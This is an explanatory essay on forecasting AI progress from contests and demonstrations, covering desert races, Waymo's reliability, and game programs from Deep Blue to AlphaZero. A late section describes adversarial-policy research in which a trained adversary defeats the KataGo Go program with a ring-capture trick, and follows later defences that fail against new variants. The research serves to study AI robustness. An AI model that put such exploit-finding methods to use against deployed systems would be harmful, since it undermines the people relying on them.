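A race with a finish line reports one fact about each vehicle, and that fact can stay the same while the technology improves enormously. To see why, suppose a vehicle is equally likely to break down on every mile, and that it travels *d* miles on average between breakdowns. Its chance of completing the 2005 course is then

$$P(\text{finish}) = e^{-132/d}$$

| Average distance between breakdowns | Chance of finishing 132 miles |
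|---|---|
| 7.4 miles | about 1 in 56 million |
| 25 miles | 0.5% |
| 50 miles | 7% |
| 100 miles | 27% |
| 200 miles | 52% |
| 400 miles | 72% |

If a team improved its vehicle from 7.4 miles to 50, the vehicle would be nearly seven times as reliable but would still almost certainly fail to finish. Another fourfold improvement would give it an even chance. Someone who checked only whether any vehicle had finished would miss most of this progress and then see what looked like a sudden breakthrough.

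The formula is only a rough guide, because real breakdowns cluster at hairpins and fences. Clustering can make the jump even more abrupt, since fixing one fault may get a vehicle past every hazard of the same kind.

The distances the vehicles covered and the reasons they failed provide information that the bare result doesn't. When only the bare result is available, its weight depends on *s*, the chance of success if the hypothesis is true. Failure has probability 1 − *s* if the hypothesis is true and at most 1 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is at least 1 − *s*. If someone who believed the hypothesis gave the vehicles only a 15% chance of success, the vehicles' failure can't reduce the odds of the hypothesis by more than 15%.

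### Driverless taxis within twenty years

Imagine a forecaster in early March 2004 who gives a 30% probability to driverless taxis within about twenty years. The forecaster thinks that every vehicle will fail with probability 0.85 if the taxis are coming, and with probability 0.97 if they aren't. After the race,

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.85}{0.97} \approx 0.376$$

which is a probability of 27%. The forecast has dropped by less than three points after a result that many people called a fiasco. Had any vehicle finished, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.15/0.03 = 5, and the forecast would have jumped to 68%.

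A failure by a mature technology would justify a larger change in the forecast. If the chance of failure had been 0.3 if taxis were coming and 0.7 if they were not, the same 30% forecast would have fallen to 16%.

Before the second race, the forecaster puts the probability that at least one vehicle will finish at 0.5 if the taxis are coming and 0.15 if they aren't. Five vehicles finish. The likelihood ratio is about 3.3, which raises the odds from 0.376 to 1.25 and the forecast from 27% to about 56%. A second failure would have lowered the forecast to 18%.

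The 2007 race should have moved the forecast less, because the 2005 result had made another success more likely whether or not taxis were coming. If the probability of success in 2007 was 0.7 with taxis coming and 0.5 without, the race raises the forecast from 56% to about 64%.

These numbers look sensible partly because we know the outcome. By 2025 the company Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, as Buntz reports, and it's tempting to pick likelihoods that would have favoured that outcome. The 0.15, the chance of a finish in a future without taxis, is the easiest to get wrong. In plenty of futures, robots can cross an empty desert but can't carry passengers through a city, so a sceptic in 2005 might have chosen 0.35. That would have raised the forecast only to 35%, while 0.05 would have raised it to 79%.

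The twenty-year deadline has the same problem. A forecaster who had used a ten-year deadline would also have raised their estimate after Stanley's win, and the new estimate would have been less accurate.

What people wrote at the time provides a partial check on these figures. The organisers' low expectations support a high probability of failure in 2004 on either hypothesis. The figures for 2005 have much less support, because Tether, Whittaker and the reporters left remarks rather than probabilities. The 2004 figures therefore deserve more trust than the jump to 56%.

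### Questions to ask of a failed contest

The weight of a failure as evidence depends partly on who set the test. DARPA chose a course that it expected to defeat everyone, so the defeat was weak evidence. A developer's failure on a test it designed for its own product is much stronger evidence, because developers normally choose tests they expect to pass. Organisers may also make a test harder as competitors improve, as DARPA did for the final of its later robotics contest, so a steady failure rate can hide steady progress.

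If thirteen vehicles fail for the same reason, their failures are little more than one piece of evidence, and the forecast depends on whether anyone can remove that cause. After the 2004 race, the two leading teams suspected that they had both relied on satellite navigation in the wrong way. Urmson and colleagues later found that Sandstorm's position errors had contributed to its failure, but were small enough that its software should have corrected them. Other failures, such as locked brakes and a half-open throttle, had nothing to do with satellite navigation. This mix of ordinary faults suggests hurried engineering, which more time can fix, but a long list of faults can also mean that many more remain undiscovered.

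How long teams have been trying matters for the same reason. DARPA had announced the first race only in early 2003, and Sandstorm's builders had cut important features to be ready in time. If experienced teams had been failing on a similar course for ten years, forecasters could have attributed another failure more to the difficulty of the problem and less to the schedule.

Finally, a forecaster should find out when the next trial is. DARPA announced the second race within a day of the first, so forecasters didn't need to decide in March 2004 what the failure meant. It would have been more useful to write down how far they expected the vehicles to get next time if driverless taxis were coming, and how far if they weren't. A best distance of 15 miles in 2005 would have been much weaker evidence for driverless taxis than one of 100, even though neither would have won the prize.

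## Why a successful demonstration can precede a usable product by decades

In July 1995, a computer steered a minivan for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, or about 98% of the trip, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). Two researchers from the university, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, rode in the minivan on the trip, which was called No Hands Across America. Nine years later, DARPA's first desert race ended without a finisher. The general public could not hail a driverless taxi anywhere in the United States until October 2020.

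Much of that 25-year wait was about reliability, the gap between doing something once and doing it every time.

### The other two per cent

The van's program, RALPH, only analysed video of the road to find the centre of the lane, using painted lines, road edges, ruts and even the position of the car in front. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*, the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. They also had to take the wheel on newly paved, unmarked roads and when low sun or shadows interfered with the program.

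This was still an advance. In Time's *ON THE ROAD WITH ALVINN*, an earlier system from the same team lurches across the highway at 88 km/h and nearly lands in a ditch before Jochem grabs the wheel. Germany also had a strong group, and Roos reports on History.com that one of its cars drove more than 1,050 miles to Denmark at up to 111 miles per hour.

A van that steers itself for 98% of a trip can still need a person to step in often. If the 50 hand-steered miles came in half-mile stretches, the researchers would have taken over about a hundred times, or once every 28 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. Not every takeover prevents a crash, but by any reasonable estimate of how many do, the van was thousands of times less reliable than human drivers.

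The share of miles that a car drives itself is also a poor measure of progress. In 2015 a car equipped by the supplier Delphi travelled about 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York and drove itself for 99% of the way, according to Carnegie Mellon University. That share was only one percentage point higher than twenty years earlier, although the technology had changed almost completely.

Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that the team had expected fully autonomous driving to take another 10 to 20 years, and said that commercial vehicles were probably still 5 or 10 years away. The first forecast was at least five years too early, and the second was about right. The team had ridden in the van and seen what made it fail, which may be why the trip didn't lead them to expect autonomous driving much sooner.

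### From Google's project to a paid service

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. The first target was to drive ten 100-mile routes without a person taking over, and the team met it by late 2010. A route counted once the car had completed it, however many attempts that took, so meeting the target did not show that the car could drive the routes reliably.

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in one of Google's self-driving cars. The project became Waymo in 2016 and launched a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, but employees sat behind the wheel on most rides. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, ten years after the team had finished its ten routes.

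Executives had expected much faster progress. The table sets some of their best-known forecasts beside what happened.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will have access to self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in one city in 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan: several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance, which needs an attentive driver |
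| August 2016 | Ford: a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021 | Ford launched no such car, and its self-driving partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk of Tesla: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
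| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

People remember these forecasts partly because they failed, so the table can't show how often carmakers were wrong. But it shows that companies with very different methods made the same error, all after seeing impressive cars.

Chris Urmson, who had worked on Carnegie Mellon's desert racers before leading Google's self-driving project, publicly changed his mind about how soon the technology would arrive. In a 2015 talk he said his team was determined that his 11-year-old elder son, who could get a driving licence in four and a half years, wouldn't need one. A year later he told another audience that the technology might take three years or thirty, or a bit of both, meaning that it would come first to places with good weather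 and easy roads. The second forecast was better, since Waymo began in the suburbs of Phoenix and spread from there.

Once the service worked, it grew quickly. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver fourteen years after the project began, and Waymo (2024) put the total at over 22 million by June 2024. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which extrapolated to a million by early 2026. That date was probably a little early, since the rate would still be slightly below a million a week in September 2026 if the Bloomberg estimate relayed in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) is right.

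### What a run without failures proves

A developer who has seen no failures may still have an unreliable system. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction *p* of trials, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate that would make such a clean run a 1-in-20 event:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

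If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A forecaster who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would reach almost the same limit.

After a hundred trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. The approximation is poor for small numbers of trials, where the exact formula gives a limit of 26% after ten successes and 95% after one. A single successful demonstration shows that a machine can do a job, but gives almost no information about how often it will succeed.

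Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 with no deaths, and with trained drivers ready to take over. By the same rule, that record showed only that their death rate was less than about 210 times the human one.

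The 275 million miles is a minimum, because one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

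These numbers can't fully explain the long wait. Waymo opened its service with far fewer than 275 million driverless miles. The company relied on simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving, and regulators allowed it to proceed. The harder problem was that the cars kept encountering situations they handled badly.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. Waymo still considers this too few miles to compare deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so few that an improvement would be hard to demonstrate.

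The evidence is strong for less rare events. Waymo estimates that its cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used federally required crash reports and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That advantage is smaller than the one in Waymo's figures, though the two comparisons count different kinds of crashes.

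Waymo's service is large, covering 15 American cities according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In California, it provided about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, so it doesn't measure how the cars perform elsewhere. The 3/*n* rule likewise applies only when future trials resemble past ones.

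In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It had already stopped using freeways, and returned to them at the end of July. Its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then withdrew from freeways everywhere. Later that month it issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars, one because they had entered closed lanes and the other because they didn't reliably stay stopped for police hand signals.

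School buses have been another persistent problem. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software fix to stop its cars from passing buses that were letting children on or off. A year later, federal regulators began examining whether the fix had worked, and most of the incidents reported to them had happened after the installation, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

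Seventeen years after the project started, the cars were still mishandling ordinary events on American roads. That doesn't make the service a failure, and a car can be much safer than a human driver overall while making mistakes that few humans would make.

### What the 1995 drive should have changed

A public driverless car service opened in 2020, 25 years after the 1995 drive and 16 years after the 2004 race. It was a mistake to expect such a service soon after the drive, and also to dismiss driverless cars after the race.

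Both mistakes come from treating "will it work?" and "when?" as one question. A forecaster in 1995 might have given driverless taxis a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, a 40% chance of arriving in ten to thirty years, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. The same forecaster might have thought that a drive like that summer's had a 90% chance of happening in the first case, 80% in the second, and 30% in the third.

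| Arrival of driverless taxis | Before the drive | After the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 20% | 29% |
| In 10 to 30 years | 40% | 52% |
| Later or never | 40% | 19% |

The drive halves the probability of "later or never", but it hardly helps to choose between the two earlier periods, because a good highway demonstration was likely in both. The odds of the first against the second rise only from 0.50 to 0.56.

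To estimate when a technology will be ready, a forecaster needs to know its failure rate and how fast that rate is falling. Suppose a self-driving car needs one takeover every 28 miles. Reaching one failure every 500,000 miles would require doubling that distance about 14 times. If each doubling takes one year, the technology is ready in 2009; if each takes two, it is ready in 2023. The forecaster can't tell from a single trip which pace is closer, however well the trip goes. Two trips a few years apart, with every takeover recorded, would at least give a first estimate.

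### When other kinds of AI face the same delay

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right, so errors compound. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

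A system needs about a tenth of the error rate to do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. Demonstrations usually show short jobs, so a system can look almost perfect in one even if it would nearly always fail at the long version.

People who expect similar delays in other uses of AI point to two features of driving. Unusual situations are so varied that a developer can fix hundreds of them and still meet a new one every day. And some errors do so much harm that even a low rate is unacceptable. Medicine, power grid control, and any job where an AI system acts for a long time without supervision seem to share both features.

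The usual reply is that most intellectual work can tolerate more mistakes. A bad paragraph or a broken program usually does no harm if someone notices the problem before using it. Chatbots and coding assistants became popular products while still making frequent mistakes, because users could ignore a wrong answer or ask again.

The arithmetic supports this reply when checking takes little effort. Suppose the system checks each step of the 100-step job and retries a step once if the check finds an error. If the check finds every error, the chance of completing the job rises from 37% to 99%. The chance is 90% if the check finds nine errors in ten, and 60% if it finds half. Repeating the whole job also works if somebody can recognise a good result. Ten independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, will produce at least one success 99% of the time.

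Human drivers also set an unusually high standard. On a task where people make a mistake one time in a hundred, about 300 trials without a mistake would be enough to show that a machine is no worse. Showing the same for driving takes 275 million miles without a death, because human drivers cause so few deaths per mile.

Waymo itself relies on making errors less serious. When a car is unsure, it can stop and ask a remote employee for help. Hubbard counts 161,824 of these stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. A car that needed a person inside to take the wheel that often would not be called driverless. But a short wait at the kerb is tolerable, so the company can run a taxi service with thousands of these stops a day. Stopping is less useful on a freeway, which may be part of why freeways have been harder.

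Both remedies depend on conditions that often don't hold. If the system has misunderstood the task, it will fail the same way each time, so its attempts aren't independent. Checking can also take as much effort as doing the work, as with a long legal analysis whose errors only another expert would spot. Some mistakes can't be undone by the time anyone finds them.

How much delay to allow for depends on what is being forecast. A forecast that AI will draft most routine office documents, with people reviewing them, needs to allow for only a small part of the 25 years that driverless cars took. A forecast of general AI needs to allow for more, because general AI has to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, including work where errors are rare, serious and hard to see. A forecaster who has watched a system do such work well once should ask how often a person had to step in, just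 as an observer of the minivan in 1995 should have asked how often someone had to take the wheel.

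## What superhuman results in games say about general ability

The best game programs have the opposite problem from the early self-driving cars. Each beats almost everyone it plays, but at only one game. A win is therefore evidence about general AI only to the extent that the program's method works on other tasks, and the score gives almost no information about that. Engineers can reach superhuman play either by writing down what experts know about one game or by building a program that could learn many things, and spectators can't tell which they did.

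### Deep Blue and Watson

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, forty years after the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be champion within ten years. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second on chips IBM designed only for chess. It scored each position on thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. Grandmasters helped its engineers work out these features and also prepared its opening moves.

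*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) says that programs of this kind cannot be applied to other problems "without significant human effort". IBM retired Deep Blue after the match and reused its parallel hardware design for work such as financial modelling, but the chess knowledge had no other use.

IBM's next contest was *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues are full of puns and allusions. In February 2011, IBM's Watson system won $77,147 against two of the show's greatest champions, who won $24,000 and $21,600. Watson searched a huge store of text for possible answers and rated each one with more than a hundred scoring methods, which IBM had weighted using old clues with known answers. Watson looked much broader than Deep Blue because a clue could be about almost anything, but the task was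 narrower than it looked, since about 95% of the show's answers were titles of Wikipedia articles.

The day after the final episode, IBM announced a plan to apply Watson to medicine, with the first products due in 18 to 24 months. The best-known product, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. Nobody had a large archive of cancer cases with agreed right answers, so doctors at a New York hospital trained it partly on invented patients. Internal IBM documents that reporters obtained in 2018 described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. A Texas cancer centre had already dropped a separate Watson project after spending $62 million on it. In 2022, IBM sold most of its health data business.

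A forecaster could learn more from the medical products than from the quiz, because the products tested whether the method worked on a different task. When a developer succeeds at one task and names the next, it is usually worth waiting for the second result.

### How long people expected Go to take

According to Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, the *New York Times* suggested Go as the next challenge two months after Deep Blue's win. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told the paper that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", but a computer did so 19 years later. The paper's reporter recalled Hut's remark in a 2016 article reprinted in the Deccan Herald.

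Hut had reasons for this. In 1997 a bright beginner could beat every existing Go program after a few months of practice. Brute-force search, which had worked for chess, looked hopeless for Go. Dean (2026) calculates in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that a game of about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each, has roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. That is more than 10²⁰⁰ times as many as in chess. The programmer David Fotland told the *Times* that brute-force search was "utterly worthless for Go". He was right, but that didn't mean a better method would take a century to find.

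The better method, Monte Carlo tree search, began to appear about nine years later. It plays many quick simulated games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. By 2007 a program using a new algorithm could take on strong human players, according to Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*. In 2009 the program Fuego beat a top professional on a small board, although it "knew nothing about the game beyond the basic rules", its builders wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*.

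On the full board, programs still needed a handicap, which in Go means extra stones at the start. A program beat a professional with nine extra stones in 2008, and another, Crazy Stone, beat a former Japanese champion with four in 2013. A straight line through those two results reaches zero in 2017. Few people seem to have drawn that line, perhaps because programs had been stuck at about four stones for a couple of years. Crazy Stone's creator, Rémi Coulom, guessed in 2014 that a win without a handicap might take another ten years. That was also the usual view among researchers, according to *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (吳, 2026). As with the desert races, the size of the shortfall was a better guide to future results than the fact that the machines kept losing.

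The best-timed forecast came from Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, who predicted in 2007 that a machine would play Go at world-champion level within ten years. A machine did so nine years later, but not by brute force, which had worked in chess and which Hsu expected to work in Go. If brute force had been enough, the win would have been much weaker evidence about general AI.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

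DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo from what Dean calls fairly standard pieces. It first trained a neural network on about 30 million moves by strong human players to predict such players' moves. This network beat Pachi, an older Go program, in 11% of games. DeepMind then had the network play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it after each game to make the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. Its win rate against Pachi rose to 85%.

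The improved network played another 30 million games against itself, and DeepMind used these games to train a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. In a match, AlphaGo looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. The network trained on human moves suggested which moves to examine, and the second network helped score the positions they led to.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that, according to its network trained on human games, a person would have had a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing. The move turned out to be good, so AlphaGo was clearly doing more than copying human players.

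This was already better evidence of a general method than Deep Blue had been, but there was still reason for caution, because AlphaGo had started from human games and Go suited its networks unusually well. Silver and colleagues point out that rotating a Go board doesn't change what the position means, and that captures depend on neighbouring points, much as the features of an image do. In chess, by contrast, pieces can move across the whole board and pawns move only forwards.

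The next two versions addressed both points. AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, learned Go without training on human games. Two months later, AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from random play and the rules. DeepMind used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for all three games.

After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program of the same general type as Deep Blue. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws. Critics said the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer rematch in 2018, by 155 games to 6, with 839 draws.

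Here, "general" meant only that the same learning procedure carried over from one game to the next. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

That procedure was also useful outside board games. Dean says that its successor, MuZero, learned Atari video games without being given the rules, and that the same approach improved YouTube's video compression by about 4%. Specialised versions brought gains of 5% to 30% in areas such as chip layout and sorting routines. These results are real but modest, and engineers first had to turn each problem into something like a game.

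吳 also traces AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to AlphaGo's method of learning by playing itself. Dean doubts this connection and seems to be right, since AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had already measured. If a laboratory succeeds twice with different methods, the second success is not evidence that the first method was general.

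### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side can see only in part. In August 2018 OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, lost two games to professional players at the game's world championship in Vancouver. Eight months later it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

The version that lost in August had trained for less than two months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the training run started on 30 June 2018 and lasted ten months, with the same learning algorithm throughout. The version that beat OG had used about eight times as much computing power as the August version, and it won 99.9% of games against it. A forecaster who knew in August that the system was still improving, and that OpenAI could afford to keep training it, had little reason to lower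 a forecast because of those losses.

The win had limits too. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. Programmers had written fixed rules for buying items and designed rewards for intermediate steps such as gathering resources. The program received data directly from the game rather than from images of the screen.

The system's gains came from engineering changes as well as extra computing. Engineers changed the system more than twenty times during the run. When they trained a new copy from scratch on the final design, it needed about a fifth as much computing as the original and beat it in over 98% of games.

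Berner and colleagues suggested that their method could solve any game between two opposing teams that a developer can simulate in parallel on a huge scale. Many games meet those conditions, but few jobs do. However, OpenAI had already used the same training platform to teach a robot hand to turn a block, which was some sign of wider use.

### Four questions about the method

Four questions help a forecaster judge how far a method is likely to carry over.

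| | Deep Blue | Watson | AlphaGo and AlphaZero | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much human knowledge of the game did the developers build in? | A great deal | A great deal | AlphaGo: 30 million human moves. AlphaZero: only the rules | No human games, but hand-designed rewards and some scripted actions |
| Do the rules give a perfect simulator? | Yes | No, but old clues came with answers | Yes | Yes, the game itself |
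| Did the same program learn other tasks? | No | IBM tried medicine, with poor results | The algorithm did, but each game needed a new network | The training system did, but the trained network didn't |
| Did more computing power alone improve it? | Yes, but only at chess | Mostly it gave faster answers | Yes | Largely, alongside engineering changes |

Most game results are weaker evidence of general ability because they depend on a simulator. A program with a perfect simulator can play millions of games at almost no cost and find out for certain who won each one. No comparable simulator exists for the work of a manager or a nurse. When a method depends on a simulator, a forecaster should expect it to spread first to tasks where a computer can check the answer.

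If a method improves with more computing power and no new ideas, the timing of its progress is easier to forecast, because it depends largely on money and chips rather than discoveries. But that progress may not extend beyond the game. Faster chips made Deep Blue better at chess without bringing it any closer to doing anything else.

The most useful question is whether the program learned other tasks, because the answer is a direct measure of general ability. It's also the hardest question to answer on the day of the match. In March 2016, nobody outside DeepMind could have known that AlphaGo's method would work for chess.

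### Why AlphaZero counted for more than Deep Blue

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to general AI within thirty years and is waiting to see whether a machine will become the best player at some game. This could happen either because engineers build in enough knowledge of that one game or because a general learning method masters it.

| Result | Probability if general AI is coming by the date | Probability if it isn't |
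|---|---|---|
| Game-specific engineering wins | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A general learning method wins | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The machine doesn't win | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Someone who hears only that the machine won should use a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which raises the forecast from 20% to 24%. If they then learn that engineers built in the knowledge, as with Deep Blue, the ratio becomes 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the forecast goes back to 20%. If a general method won, as with AlphaZero, the ratio is 3, which raises the forecast from the original 20% to 43%.

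The argument about Deep Blue depends mostly on the two 0.6s. Chess programs had been getting steadily stronger for decades as computers got faster, so by 1997 a win was likely soon whatever the prospects for general AI. If anything, the match was more informative about chess, because many researchers had hoped that playing it well would require something like human thought, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't.

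The ratio of 3 is easier to dispute. A sceptic could say that a general method for board games was nearly as likely in a world without general AI, and replace 0.1 with 0.2. The forecast would then rise only to 27%. Applying the full ratio to AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in turn would also be wrong, because each success made the next more likely. If a forecaster who had already taken AlphaGo Zero into account gave AlphaZero's success a probability of 0.8 with general AI coming and 0.6 without, the ratio for AlphaZero would be only about 1.3.

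### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

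The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the ring, often one move before. A human player would see the danger much earlier.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

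Searching more positions before each move helps KataGo against the adversary, but only somewhat. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 "visits" per move, where a visit is roughly one position examined. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others.

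| Defence | Win rates of new adversaries, with KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | 91% at 512 visits; a different adversary won 65% at 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512, falling to 4% at 4,096; a different adversary won 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% at 65,536 |

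The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions, according to the research group's summary, *Beyond the Board*. But every defence stopped the attacks it was trained against and failed against new ones, most of which were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

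KataGo is still strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he started with two extra stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He also had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Even so, most people in the Go world had expected him to lose. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treated the result as an encouraging sign for humanity, without mentioning the extra stones in its headline.

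"Superhuman" describes how well a system does against its usual opponents, and its worst performance can be far below that. How much this matters depends on the job. A program that fails only when someone looks for its weaknesses may be fine for planning deliveries but dangerous for approving payments.

Such a weakness is also hard to find by letting people play against the system. OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that opponents abandoned. This was a sensible test, and 29 teams did beat it. But Go players had used KataGo for about three years before researchers found the ring attack, using a program built to look for weaknesses.

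### Frozen skills and reusable methods

*Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that results like these say little about general AI because general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after what Bouchard says was 60,000 years of simulated play. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

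It then stopped improving. Bouchard suggests that an AI system has the advantage in five games played in one sitting, but that a human who played it a hundred times in a month would study it and start winning. Some top players believed they had done this to AlphaStar, though the evidence is anecdotal.

KataGo provides better evidence for the same point. Someone can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few minutes, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after many months of extra training. AlphaZero needed a new network for each game, which also fits Bouchard's view.

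Learning more slowly than humans is a serious obstacle for AI mainly where experience is scarce. AlphaZero played far more chess than any human ever has, but because the games were simulated, it needed only hours. Bouchard's example of scarce experience is psychotherapy, where privacy keeps most sessions from being recorded.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a training method can be reused even if the skill it produced is fixed. OpenAI Five learned through proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that makes a network more likely to repeat choices that earned more reward than expected, while limiting how much the network changes at each step. In 2022 OpenAI used the same algorithm to train language models to follow instructions, with the reward based on people's ratings of answers. That work led to ChatGPT. Since 2024 developers have also trained models by trial and error on mathematics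 and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes the process quite similar to training on a game.

The record supports this reply, but much of the method didn't carry over. Language models got most of their breadth from predicting text, which didn't come from work on games. The tree search that was essential to AlphaGo has been less useful for language, where there are far more possible continuations than in Go. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its R1 model, couldn't make it work well enough, and used simpler trial and error instead.

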